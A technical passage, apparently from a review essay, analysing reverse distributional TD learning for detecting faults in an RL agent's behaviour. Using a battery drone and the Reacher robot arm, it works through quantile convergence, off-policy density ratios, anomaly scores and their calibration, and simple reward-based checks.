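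If we run the reverse version of this procedure on the drone by hand with 20 quantiles, L3 gets 18 values at 1 and two at 4, which is close to the true distribution. L1 gets two values at 2, fourteen at 3 and four at 6. But the exact 97.5% quantile at L1 is 9, and a healthy drone there has used 9 or more about 3% of the time. The upper tail is too short because every round discards the rarest routes at each location before their totals can reach the next one. This is a problem for monitoring, which depends on the tail, even though the averages are barely affected (3.5 at L1 instead of 3.51).

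Given recordings of the deployed policy itself, a simple way to avoid this problem is to compare the quantile estimates with the totals the drone actually observed, or to keep a histogram of those totals for each location. This is the counterpart of setting λ = 1 in Reverse TD.

There can be more than one fixed point. Rowland and colleagues give a two-state example with fixed rewards of 2 and −1 in which the estimated medians keep moving within a region and never settle. This can happen when a range of values all qualify as the same quantile. The drone would have this problem with five quantiles per state. The highest would be the 90% quantile, and since a drone at L3 has used 1 with probability exactly 0.9 and otherwise at least 4, any value in the gap between 1 and 4 qualifies. None of the 20 quantile levels that Zhang and colleagues chose falls on such a gap.

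*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bounds on how fast the estimates converge in a finite run. If every state is updated T times with step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/T, the largest error in any of the m quantiles falls roughly as √(m/T). Doubling the number of quantiles therefore takes about twice as much data for the same accuracy. With a constant step size, the effect of the starting values fades quickly, but the estimates then fluctuate in a band whose width grows with the square root of the step size.

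This rate holds even for extreme quantiles. The pull on them is very weak, like the +0.0125 in the example above, but Cheng and colleagues show that the noise in their updates is correspondingly small. The proof assumes that rewards vary smoothly over a range, so it doesn't cover a drone whose moves each earn a reward of exactly −1 or −2.

Both analyses concern forward returns. Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact reverse operator contracts, but they don't prove that the quantile algorithm they run converges. When the data come from the policy under study, much of the forward theory should carry over, because the drone's history read backwards is a Markov chain and Reverse TD is ordinary TD on that chain. It is much less clear what happens when the data come from a different policy.

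### Learning from another policy's data

Zhang and colleagues collect data with a drone that chooses its direction at random, with equal probability, at every location. From this data they learn the return distributions for the healthy policy, which goes clockwise one time in ten, without training on any of that policy's own flights. This off-policy learning lets engineers prepare a monitor before the policy has flown, or prepare monitors for many policies from one set of recordings.

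The data then contain the wrong mixture of arrivals. Half of the coin-tossing drone's arrivals at L1 come from the charger, when the figure for the healthy policy is a tenth. Backward probabilities are proportional to d(s′) π(a | s′) p(s | s′, a), and the recordings get two of these three factors wrong. The physics p is the same for both policies. The other two need a correction each:

- The action ratio, π(a | s′) / μ(a | s′), compares how likely the two policies are to choose the recorded action. Here μ is the policy that gathered the data.
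- The state density ratio, dπ(s′) / dμ(s′), compares how much of their time the two policies spend in the previous state.

Multiplying each update by both ratios restores the right mixture. Forward TD with a table needs only the first ratio, because it averages over what happens after a given state, and visiting that state too often only speeds up learning there. Reverse TD also needs the second, because it averages over where the agent came from, and a previous state that is too common in the data would otherwise get too much weight.

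For the drone, the action ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a clockwise move and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a counterclockwise one. These weights turn the even split of arrivals at L1 into the correct proportions, 0.1 from the charger and 0.9 from L2. The density ratio is 1 everywhere because the drone spends a quarter of its time at each location under both policies. Zhang and colleagues weight their loss by the action ratio alone, which is correct for the drone because the density ratio would not change the weights.

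The paper describes the Reacher setup as the same as the drone's apart from the task, and mentions no density ratio. The recordings come from a trained policy with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to its actions, and the policy under study is the same one with noise of 0.1. With five times the noise, the arm presumably spends its time in different positions and at different speeds, so the density ratio is unlikely to be 1. Without the ratio, the network does not learn quite the distribution of returns that is normal for the deployed policy. The size of the error depends on the arm's movements, and the paper reports no measurement of it.

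The action ratios also cause trouble there, even though they are correct. Each action consists of two numbers, one per joint. If x₁ and x₂ are the noise in each, the ratio is

25 · exp(−48 (x₁² + x₂²))

which ranges from 25 for an action with no noise down to almost nothing. Ignoring the clipping of actions to their allowed range, about 72% of the recorded moves get a weight below 0.01. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average with the same variance. It is the number of samples divided by the mean squared weight (when the mean weight is 1), which here is 3.57 per joint and 12.8 for both. So about one recorded move in 13 effectively counts, or ten in a batch of 128. The drone does far better, with a mean squared weight of 1.64.

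Correcting whole routes would be worse than correcting single moves, because the weight for an observed total is the product of the ratios for every move since the last reset, and such products quickly become extreme. The histogram works well on the policy's own flights but is a poor choice here, which is a good reason to learn from one-step targets.

### GenTD and the density ratio

Zhang and colleagues prove that Reverse TD for averages converges off-policy when it is given the true density ratio. In practice nobody has the true ratio, and the proof doesn't cover estimated ones. Xu and colleagues addressed this problem a year later, and one of their examples shows what goes wrong without the ratio.

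The example has three states in a row. The agent moves up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1, and it stays in place if a move would take it off the row. Each step that starts in an end state earns a reward of 1, and each step that starts in the middle earns 0. There are no actions to choose, so the action ratio is always 1. Left to run, the agent spends 89% of its time in the top state, 10% in the middle and 1% at the bottom, but the data contain each state equally often. As a result, 90% of arrivals in the middle state come from the bottom in the data, whereas 90% come from the top when the agent runs.

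The true reverse values are 8.16, 9.04 and 9.02, from bottom to top. (The paper gives the discount as 0.99, but these figures correspond to 0.9.) Xu and colleagues test gradient TD, a standard off-policy method that minimises the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, averaged over the recorded data. They give it a perfect feature, equal to the true value in every state, so the correct weight is 1. Gradient TD instead learns a weight of 0.6025, which makes every estimate about 40% too low. In the forward problem, a perfect feature would have been enough to recover the true values, because they satisfy the forward equation in every state, regardless of how often each state appears in the data.

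The error comes from the mixture of previous states, not from the gradient method. Even with a separate table entry for each state, reverse TD would converge on the same data to 6.55, 6.90 and 6.55, which is also badly wrong. No amount of extra data or flexibility in the estimates would remove the error.

Their remedy, GenTD, learns the missing ratio alongside the values. It learns weights that average 1 and make the recorded data look stationary, meaning that one more step under the policy of interest leaves the weighted distribution unchanged. One set of parameters adjusts the weights, while an opposing set is trained to find states where inflow and outflow still differ. GenTD then multiplies each TD update by the current weight. The method requires the policy of interest but not the one that gathered the data, which makes it useful for old recordings of uncertain origin.

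Xu and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in GenTD's parameters falls in proportion to 1/T, down to a floor set by how well the chosen features can represent the ratio. At the optimum, the error in the estimated values is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any combination of the value features could achieve. This bound is zero if the features can represent the values exactly, but otherwise it can be loose, since the factor is 200 for a discount of 0.99.

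One test used a seven-state problem to estimate how the stationary distribution responds to small changes in the policy. GenTD came close to the correct answer, but gradient TD stayed far from it, even with features that could represent the answer exactly.

The guarantee covers average returns estimated from linear features with a constant discount below 1. The Reacher setup meets none of these conditions, because it uses a neural network, 20 quantiles and a discount that switches between 0 and 1. The weights would still be useful there, since they correct the mixture of previous states regardless of what the algorithm then learns about it, and multiplying the quantile loss by them would be a small change. But engineers who can record the deployed policy under normal conditions need neither ratio, and recording it is easier for most monitoring.

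## Turning one observed return into an anomaly score

A healthy drone at L3 has used 1% of its battery on nine visits out of ten and 6% on one visit in a thousand. After the navigation fault, it has usually used 6% there. To decide whether to raise an alarm, the owner needs a rule for comparing the drone's battery use with the learned distribution. Zhang and colleagues use the two to compute an anomaly score between 0 and 1, but leave open how high it must be to justify an alarm.

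### The score and its tolerance

The score is one minus the learned probability that a normal return lies within a tolerance Δ of the observed return x:

score(x) = 1 − P(x − Δ ≤ Ḡ ≤ x + Δ)

The probability comes from the learned distribution for the drone's current location. Continuous returns need a tolerance, because any exact value has probability zero and would score 1. Zhang and colleagues use a tolerance of Δ = 1, which is 1% of the drone's battery.

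The drone's exact distributions show how the score behaves without learning error. At L3, the band around a reading of 1 runs from 0 to 2 and contains 90% of normal returns, so the score is 0.10. The band around a reading of 6 contains 1.6% of them, so the score is 0.98.

The same tolerance also hides the navigation fault at L1. A healthy drone there has usually used 3, while one with the fault has usually used 2. The bands around 2 and 3 both contain exactly these two readings, so both readings score 0.17. Even a reading of 4, which a healthy drone can never produce at L1, scores only 0.26.

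| Tolerance Δ | L3: 1 (usual when healthy) | L3: 6 (usual after the fault) | L1: 3 (usual when healthy) | L1: 2 (usual after the fault) | L1: 4 (impossible when healthy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Widening the band never raises a score and may lower it, whether the drone is healthy or faulty, and an infinite band never produces an alarm. Narrowing the band to 0.5 reveals the fault at L1 but raises the score of the usual healthy reading from 0.17 to 0.27. If the owner treats any score above 0.5 as an alarm, then with Δ = 1 a healthy drone at L1 sets off an alarm 17% of the time and a faulty one only 10% of the time, so an alarm is evidence against a fault. With Δ = 0.5, the rates are 27% for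 a healthy drone and 99.9% for a faulty one.

The best tolerance also differs between locations. On 8% of its visits to L3, a healthy drone has used 4 after one detour. That harmless reading scores 0.92 with Δ = 1 but almost 0 with Δ = 3, and the faulty reading of 6 still scores 0.90 with Δ = 3. Because Δ has the same units as the reward, a value that suits one task may not suit another. On Reacher, an average episode earns about −4, so a band of one unit either way spans half an episode's reward.

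### Smoothing and the score's floor

Treating the 20 learned quantiles as 20 equally likely points, the obvious way to use them, can make the score change abruptly. At L1, two of the points are at 2, fourteen are at 3 and four are at 6. The band around a reading of 2 ends exactly at 3, so it contains sixteen points and the score is 0.20. If a small learning error moved the fourteen estimates to 3.01, the band would contain two points and the score would be 0.90.

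Zhang and colleagues say only that separate points make the score difficult to compute. They replace each point with a normal curve of standard deviation σ = 1, centred on the quantile. The score becomes

score(x) = 1 − (1/20) Σ [Φ((x + Δ − qᵢ)/σ) − Φ((x − Δ − qᵢ)/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Small errors in the quantiles now cause only small changes in the score.

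Smoothing also gives the score a minimum. Each term in square brackets is the share of one curve that lies inside the band. This share is largest when the curve is centred on the observed return, where it equals 2Φ(Δ/σ) − 1, so the score can't fall below 2 − 2Φ(Δ/σ). With Δ = σ = 1, the minimum is about 0.32, reached only if all 20 quantiles equal the observed return. The usual healthy reading at L3 scores 0.38 instead of 0.10. At L1, readings of 3, 2 and 4 score 0.47, 0.60 and 0.62. Smoothing breaks the tie between 2 and 3 because the share of a curve inside the band depends on how far the curve is from the reading, but the gap is small.

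Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed distribution may not have the quantiles they learned. The mismatch is large at L3, where smoothing moves the 2.5% quantile from 1 to about −0.9 and gives a 14% probability of negative battery use, which is impossible.

Halving σ lowers the floor from 0.32 to 0.05, whereas adding quantiles or recordings leaves it unchanged. The theory of kernel smoothing, which estimates a distribution by placing a small curve on each observation, also supports reducing σ as data accumulate. *When lookout sees crackle* (Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner, 2026) uses the standard result that the estimate converges to the true density if the width of the curves shrinks to zero slowly enough that they still overlap. That result concerns raw observations from a smooth density, so it does not apply directly to learned quantiles of whole-number totals, but it does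 suggest that a fixed σ is a poor default.

### Why the score is not the probability of a change

Zhang and colleagues label their score the "probability of anomaly". It can't be the probability that something has changed, because it uses only the healthy distribution. That probability also depends on how common faults are and which readings they produce. Bayes' rule combines these:

P(fault | x) = π f₁(x) / [π f₁(x) + (1 − π) f₀(x)]

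Here π is the prior, the probability of the fault before anyone sees the reading. f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the probabilities of the reading from a healthy drone and from a faulty one. Suppose that the navigation fault has a prior of 1% and is the only thing that can go wrong:

| Location and reading | Score (Δ = 1, unsmoothed) | Probability if healthy | Probability if faulty | Probability of the fault |
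|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3: 1 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.1% |
| L3: 4 | 0.92 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.1% |
| L3: 6 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.729 | 88% |
| L3: 7 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.1% |
| L1: 2 | 0.17 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 8% |
| L1: 3 | 0.17 | 0.729 | 0.001 | below 0.01% |

Totals of 6 and 7 at L3 have the same score, but 6 is evidence of a policy change and 7 is evidence against one. A total of 7 nearly always comes from a drone that flew counterclockwise from the charger to L3 and made two detours. Detours are equally common under both policies, so a total of 7 is as reassuring as a total of 1. A total of 4 is reassuring for the same reason, despite its score of 0.92.

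The answer depends heavily on the prior. If only one drone in 10,000 has the fault, the probability of the fault after a reading of 6 at L3 is 7%. The owner also needs a list of every possible fault. A reading of 3 at L3 is impossible both for a healthy drone and for one with the navigation fault, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. This is solved by adding the engine fault, which produces that reading on about 45% of visits. Zhang and colleagues avoided Bayes' rule because the priors depend on the application, which is a fair reason to use a simpler score. But an owner who reads a score of 0.92 as a 92% chance of a fault would be badly misled.

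### Other scores for a single reading

The most familiar alternative is the tail probability, the chance that a normal return is at least as large as the observed one. If the learned distribution is correct, raising an alarm when this probability is at most 1% keeps false alarms at or below 1% per look. A two-sided version, which doubles the smaller of the two tails, also flags unusually low returns, such as those the navigation fault produces at L1. Both versions can miss abnormal returns that fall in a gap between two peaks. For example, a return of 4 at L1 is impossible under normal conditions, but it lies between the common totals of 3 and 6 and has an ordinary tail probability of 17%.

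*Anomaly detection using surprisals* (Hyndman and Frazier, 2026) judges a reading by how improbable it is, not how extreme. A reading's "surprisal" is the negative logarithm of its probability or density, and its score is the chance that a normal reading has a surprisal at least as high. Raising an alarm when this chance is at most 1% again limits false alarms to 1%, and it can flag unlikely values anywhere in the distribution. At L1, the chance is 0 for a reading of 4, 0.14 for 2 and 1 for 3.

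Their simulation tests whether methods can detect anomalies between two peaks. They drew 990 values from two bell curves centred at −4 and 4, and planted 10 anomalies near 0. Versions of the surprisal method found between 87% and 96% of the anomalies and flagged at most 0.3% of the normal values. A standard rule based on distance from the median found none, because the anomalies were close to the median. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around each value with the density around its neighbours, found 51%.

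The drone's totals are whole numbers, so with Δ = 0.5 the band contains only the observed total. The published score is then one minus that total's probability, and it ranks readings exactly as the surprisal does. A wider band adds in the probability of neighbouring totals, which is how it hides a gap in the distribution.

Low density has its own weakness when returns are continuous, because which values have low density depends on how the returns are expressed. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this is true even when the density is known perfectly. If returns are spread evenly between 1 and 100, they all have the same density. If the same returns are converted to logarithms, the smallest ones have the lowest density, though the drone has done nothing different. The probabilities of bands of returns don't change under such a conversion,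 but someone has to choose the bands, and Δ is such a choice.

Le Lan and Dinh also discuss an older interpretation of low density as a comparison with a fault that makes every reading equally likely, though real faults make some readings more likely than others. If engineers know the distribution of readings under a particular fault, they can use the likelihood ratio, f₁(x)/f₀(x), which gives the highest possible power against that fault at any given false alarm rate. At L3 this ratio is 729 for a reading of 6 and 1/9 for a reading of 7. Raising an alarm only when the ratio is at least 100 also keeps false alarms below 1%, since a healthy drone produces each flagged reading at most 1/100 as often as a faulty one.

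The next table compares the scores at L3, with each score's threshold chosen to keep false alarms below 1%. The healthy distribution is exact, and the engine-fault figures leave out failed moves.

| Score | False alarms | Power, navigation fault | Power, engine fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score, Δ = 1, unsmoothed | 0.3% | 16% | 6% |
| Upper tail probability | 0.3% | 16% | 6% |
| Low probability (or Δ = 0.5) | 0.4% | 89% | 54% |
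| Likelihood ratio for the navigation fault | 0.1% | 89% | 4% |

The published score and the tail probability do badly because they rank a return of 7 as at least as anomalous as a 6. A healthy drone produces a 7 about 1.5% of the time, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging 7 also misses 6. The likelihood ratio has the fewest false alarms but almost never detects the engine fault, which it wasn't designed for. Low probability works well here against both faults, partly because the engine fault produces totals that a healthy drone can't. This advantage would shrink if normal returns varied smoothly.

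Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values*, note that the distributions before and after a change are usually both unknown. They propose estimating the likelihood ratio from the data on each side of an estimated change point, and prove that in large samples this performs almost as well as the true ratio. An owner with only one observed return doesn't have enough data from after the change to do this, but engineers could instead simulate the faults they expect. No score is best for faults they haven't thought of. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance against an entirely unspecified alternative.

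The ratio also limits how well any score can detect the navigation fault at L1. Each reading there is at most nine times as likely from a drone with the fault as from a healthy one, so a score's power is at most nine times its false alarm rate. If the owner accepts 1% false alarms, one reading at L1 detects the fault at most 9% of the time. Looking at another location can improve on this.

### Setting the threshold from normal recordings

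These comparisons assume that the healthy distribution is known, but the learned distribution's upper tail is too short. At L3, all 20 quantiles are 4 or lower, so an owner who trusted them would expect no false alarms from readings of 6 or more, but a healthy drone produces such readings on 1.9% of visits.

Engineers can correct the false alarm rate without correcting the distribution. They set aside some normal recordings, compute the score of each held-out return, and see where a new reading ranks among them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the resulting "conformal" p-value:

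p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of held-out returns. With 999 of them from L3 and Δ = 1, about 19 score at least as high as a reading of 6, so p is about 0.02. With Δ = 0.5, only about two do, and p is about 0.003. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1% with either tolerance, but it detects this reading only with Δ = 0.5. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) stresses that the guarantee holds for any score, but that the choice of score determines whether the result is useful. Because p depends only on how the scores rank, the floor of 0.32 does not push the false alarm rate above 1%.

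The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so the false alarm rate with one particular set can be higher than the target. For a continuous score, a result that Bates and colleagues use gives the exact distribution of this rate across calibration sets. With 999 held-out returns and a target of 1%, the rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine sets in ten. Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets, or another chosen share, but these somewhat reduce power. With 1,000 held-out returns, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

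A lower false-alarm rate requires more normal readings. Hyndman and Frazier suggest collecting enough that about ten lie beyond the threshold, which means 1,000 readings for a 1% rate and 10,000 for 0.1%. With fewer readings, they fit a smooth curve to the most surprising tenth and extrapolate from it. This could suit a robot arm with continuous returns, but it makes less sense for the drone, which has only a handful of possible totals.

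The basic guarantee assumes that the held-out returns and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Successive reverse returns break this assumption because they share most of their rewards. Taking one reading from each trip between charges would remove the overlap but underrepresent long trips, since an owner who arrives at an arbitrary moment is more likely to interrupt a long trip than a short one. Taking readings at widely spaced, fixed times avoids both problems.

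Faults hidden in the recordings usually make the monitor less sensitive. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination often pushes the false alarm rate well below its target and reduces power. If 5% of the held-out returns at L3 came from drones with the navigation fault, the p-value of a reading of 6 with Δ = 0.5 would rise to about 0.05, too high for an alarm at the 1% level. If the hidden faults instead have lower scores than normal readings, the threshold can be too low, which makes false alarms more frequent.

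Calibration must also account for the state. A single threshold of 0.9 on the unsmoothed score with Δ = 1 gives false alarms on about 3% of visits to L1 and L2 but 10% of visits to L3. Hyndman and Frazier explain that calibrating on recordings pooled across states controls only the average false-alarm rate, unless the score has the same distribution in every state. With four locations, engineers can calibrate each one separately.

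Reacher's positions and speeds vary continuously, so the arm almost never returns to exactly the same state. Engineers can pool scores from different states after putting them on a common scale, for example by converting each return into a tail probability under the learned distribution for its state. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescales its own score, which compares how well models predict movements forwards and backwards in time. At each time step, it measures how many standard deviations the score is above or below the mean of clean recordings. This corrects for changes in the normal level and spread, but not for changes in the shape of the distribution, so a value between two peaks can still look normal.

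## Experiments on the drone and a robot arm, and the role of return variance

Zhang and colleagues tested their score on the drone and on Reacher, the simulated robot arm. In both tests the score rose after the change, but it was already high before, averaging more than 0.5 for a healthy drone and more than 0.8 for a healthy arm.

### The drone experiment

The algorithm learned the healthy policy's quantiles from about 300,000 steps in which the drone chose its direction by coin toss. The drone then flew 10,000 steps under the healthy policy and another 10,000 with either the navigation fault (flying clockwise nine times in ten) or the engine fault (using 2 extra units of battery on half of all steps). Zhang and colleagues computed the score at every step and plotted the average over 30 runs.

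Zhang and colleagues gave the results only as curves. One reviewer of their paper read the scores as above 0.5 before the change and close to 1 after it, and two reviewers asked why a healthy drone should score so high.

The smoothing accounts for most of the answer, because it stops any score from falling below 0.32. At L1 to L4, the most common healthy readings score 0.47, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.49, and all other readings score higher. The average score, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is 0.52 for a healthy drone, 0.80 after the navigation fault and 0.78 after the engine fault. These averages use the exact distributions of readings, assume that the quantiles have converged and leave out failed moves. Both fault averages are lower than the reviewer's "close to 1", although nearly a third of the readings after the navigation fault score above 0.95.

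The averaged curves make the change look easier to detect than it is. A single healthy score has a standard deviation of about 0.16, while an average over 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.03. A rise from 0.52 to 0.80 is therefore about nine standard errors on the plot, but less than two standard deviations for an owner who checks one drone once.

Zhang and colleagues left the alarm threshold for future work, so they reported no false alarm rates or power. For the drone we can calculate both, for a single look at a random moment:

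| Alarm when the score exceeds | False alarms | Power, navigation fault | Power, engine fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 23% | 97% | 80% |
| 0.88 | 5% | 47% | 41% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 31% | 22% |

A common summary of such a table is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty reading scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC is about 0.88 for the navigation fault and 0.78 for the engine fault. The score contains information about both faults, but an owner who wants few false alarms will miss more than half of the faults when checking a single reading.

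### The robot arm

For Reacher, Zhang and colleagues trained a controller with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, until its return reached about −4 per episode. The deployed policy added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the controller's commands. The discount was 1 until the arm's tip came within 0.02 of the target. The discount was then 0 for one step, and the arm and target moved to new random positions.

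One of six changes began after 10,000 normal steps. Three changed the policy by raising the noise to 0.9, 1.8 or 2.7, and three changed the rewards by lowering each one by 1, 5 or 10 with probability 0.5. These are large faults. The arm accepts commands between −1 and 1, so noise of 2.7 alone would exceed that range 71% of the time, and the arm would mostly receive full torque in random directions.

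The scores rose after all six changes, but they were already above 0.8 before any change, which left little room to rise. One reviewer also found the curves so hard to read that they could not compare the settings.

Zhang and colleagues blame the high starting level on variance. When normal returns are widely spread, a band of fixed width contains few of them, so even an ordinary return gets a high score. We can check this by supposing that the returns at a state roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Smoothing adds σ² to the variance, so a return exactly at the average scores

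2 − 2Φ(Δ / √(s² + σ²))

A typical observed return is itself some distance from the average. To get the average score of a healthy arm, replace s² with 2s². With Δ = σ = 1, the results are:

| Standard deviation of normal returns | Lowest possible score | Average healthy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The paper doesn't report the standard deviation of returns on Reacher, but under this approximation an average score above 0.8 implies a standard deviation of at least 2.7. A value of 4 would fit the plot and is plausible for a task with an average return of −4 per episode.

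So variance explains the high scores. The time since the last reset is a likelier source of that variance than the randomness of the policy, which is the source Zhang and colleagues give, because noise of 0.1 is small compared with the range of commands. Reacher's state records the positions of the arm and the target and the arm's speed, but not the time since the reset. An arm that has just started and one that has missed the target for 40 steps can therefore be in the same state with very different totals. The learned distribution may also have been too wide, because the training data came from a much noisier policy, apparently without a density ratio to correct for the difference.

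Engineers could lower the scores by making Δ and σ larger and treating a healthy score of, for example, 0.5 as normal. This would make the scores easier to read, but healthy and faulty returns would overlap as much as before. If the standard deviation is 4 and a fault shifts the return by 1, a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the fault from a single return only 8% of the time.

Faults that act on every step are easier to detect because their effect on the total reward grows. With the smallest of the three reward changes, the arm's total reward is lower by an average of 5 over the first ten steps after a reset and by 10 over the first twenty. The same test would have a power of about 36% after ten steps and 77% after twenty.

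### A recursion for the variance

The variance of the reverse return obeys an equation much like the one for its average. Write W(s) for the variance at state s, and write the one-step error as

δₜ = Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) v̄(Sₜ₋₁) − v̄(Sₜ)

Subtracting v̄(Sₜ) from both sides of the definition of Ḡₜ gives

Ḡₜ − v̄(Sₜ) = δₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁) [ Ḡₜ₋₁ − v̄(Sₜ₋₁) ]

So the total's distance from its normal value has two parts, the surprise in the latest step and the discounted distance carried over from the previous state. Now square both sides and average over all the ways of arriving at s. The square produces a cross term, the product of the two parts, but its average is zero because, given the previous state, the old total averages v̄ there and is independent of the latest step. This leaves

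W(s) = Σ b(s′, a | s) [ E(δ²) + γ(s′)² W(s′) ]

where b is the backward probability from the reverse Bellman equation and E(δ²) is the average squared error for that move. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, prove the corresponding equation for forward returns by the same steps.

For the healthy drone, v̄ is 3.51 at L1, 2.68 at L2 and 1.37 at L3. A drone at L1 came from the charger with probability 0.1, and the error is then 2 − 3.51 = −1.51. Otherwise it came from L2, and the error is 1 + 2.68 − 3.51 = 0.17. The average squared error is about 0.25. Nothing carries over from the charger, and W(L2) carries over in full from L2. Treating the other locations in the same way gives three equations:

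W(L1) = 0.25 + 0.9 W(L2)

W(L2) = 0.89 + 0.1 W(L1) + 0.9 W(L3)

W(L3) = 1.22 + 0.1 W(L2)

The variances are about 2.47, 2.46 and 1.47, so the standard deviations are 1.57, 1.57 and 1.21. Nearly all the variance at L2 comes from detours, each of which adds 3 to the total. If every drone flew straight from the charger to L2, the variance there would be only 0.05.

The drone can learn W in the same way as v̄, by keeping a second table and, after each step, moving the entry for Sₜ towards δₜ² + γ(Sₜ₋₁)² W(Sₜ₋₁). Alternatively, it can learn the average squared return and subtract the square of the average return. Xu and colleagues give the forward recursion for the squared return.

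Sherstan and colleagues compared the two approaches on small forward problems, with 30 runs per setting. When the value estimates learned ten times faster than the variance estimates, the subtraction method at first produced variances well below zero, because its estimate of the average squared return lagged behind the square of the average return. The direct method rose smoothly to the correct value. It was also largely insensitive to the ratio of the two step sizes, whereas the subtraction method had larger errors unless the step sizes were equal. The direct method is the better choice for a monitor that divides by a standard deviation, because such a monitor can't use a negative variance.

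A separate variance table can also reveal errors in the learned quantiles. At L1, the 20 quantiles have a standard deviation of 1.28 instead of 1.57 because they miss the long detours, which add much more to the variance than to the average.

The score also depends on the shape of the return distribution, not just its variance. If the drone's returns at L1 were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the average healthy score would be 0.68. The actual average is 0.55 because 73% of the returns are exactly 3.

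### How many observations a small shift requires

If one look is too weak, the owner can average several. Averaging n independent observations divides the standard deviation by √n. To detect a shift of size d in one direction, the owner needs about

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² s² / d²

observations, where α is the false alarm rate, 1 − β is the power and z is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, gives the version for shifts in either direction, which replaces α with α/2.

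For a 5% one-sided test with 90% power, the two quantiles are 1.645 and 1.282, and the square of their sum is 8.56. With a standard deviation of 4 and a shift of 1, n is 8.56 × 16, or about 137. A two-sided test needs about 168. With the drone's standard deviation of 1.57 at L1, a one-sided test would need about 21 observations. Halving the shift multiplies these sample sizes by four.

The formula assumes that the average is normally distributed and that the fault doesn't change the variance. The first assumption is reasonable for 137 observations but doubtful for a handful of drone readings. Returns from different states must also be made comparable, for example by subtracting v̄(s) from each one. Most importantly, the observations must be independent.

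### Why successive returns add little

Successive reverse returns are strongly correlated because each contains most of the rewards in the one before. With a constant discount of 0.9 and independent rewards, neighbouring returns have a correlation of 0.9, and returns k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ. About 19 successive returns estimate the average as precisely as one independent return, so matching the precision of 137 independent observations takes about 2,600 steps.

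Averaging the raw rewards takes exactly as long, so an owner who can see every step gains nothing by averaging returns instead. If the returns have a standard deviation of 4 and shift by 1, each reward has a standard deviation of 1.74 and shifts by 0.1, and the formula again gives about 2,600 steps. The two results match because every reward enters the returns with total weight 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Over a long period, the average return is therefore ten times the average reward, apart from small effects at the ends.

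The drone's returns are easier to separate because the total resets at the charger, so readings from different trips share no rewards. Collecting 21 readings at L1, one per trip, would take at least 21 trips, or about 85 steps.

The discount also determines how quickly a return reflects a change. A low discount makes the return depend mostly on recent rewards and reduces its variance, but it also discards earlier rewards that could have provided evidence of a change. If the rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault lowers each of them by 1, then ten steps after the fault begins the return has dropped by 2.8 of its standard deviations with a discount of 0.9, but by only 1.3 with a discount of 0.99, because most of the longer sum still comes from before the fault. After 100 steps, the drops are 4.4 and 8.9 standard deviations, respectively. A lower discount is therefore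 better for detecting severe faults quickly, but small, lasting faults are easier to detect with a higher one.

With a constant discount, the reverse return is 1/(1 − γ) times an exponentially weighted moving average, a standard tool in industrial quality control. With the drone's discount, which is not constant, the length of the return's memory depends on the length of the trip.

### Simple checks on rewards and actions

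Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simple heuristics would outperform their method in both tests, but they don't say which ones or report a comparison. The meta-review calls this a significant weakness. It suggests counting how often the agent takes each action over a fixed number of steps, adding up the reward over the same period, or tracking the errors in the agent's existing value estimates.

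The engine fault is even easier to detect. A healthy drone uses 0, 1 or 2 units per step. With the fault, a successful move uses 3 or 4 units half the time. A healthy drone never produces these rewards, so a single one proves that something has changed. Each step with the fault has a 49.5% chance of producing one, so the chance of detection is 97% within five steps and 99.9% within ten, with no false alarms. The drone can store the result in a single bit, which an owner can read weeks later.

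For the navigation fault, the reward for each move shows its direction. A clockwise move is nine times as likely under the faulty policy as under the healthy one, and a counterclockwise move is one-ninth as likely. The drone can run a form of CUSUM, using a counter that goes up by one after a clockwise move and down by one after a counterclockwise move, but never below zero. If the drone raises an alarm when the counter reaches 5, it gives a false alarm about once in 83,000 moves when healthy and detects the fault after about six moves on average.

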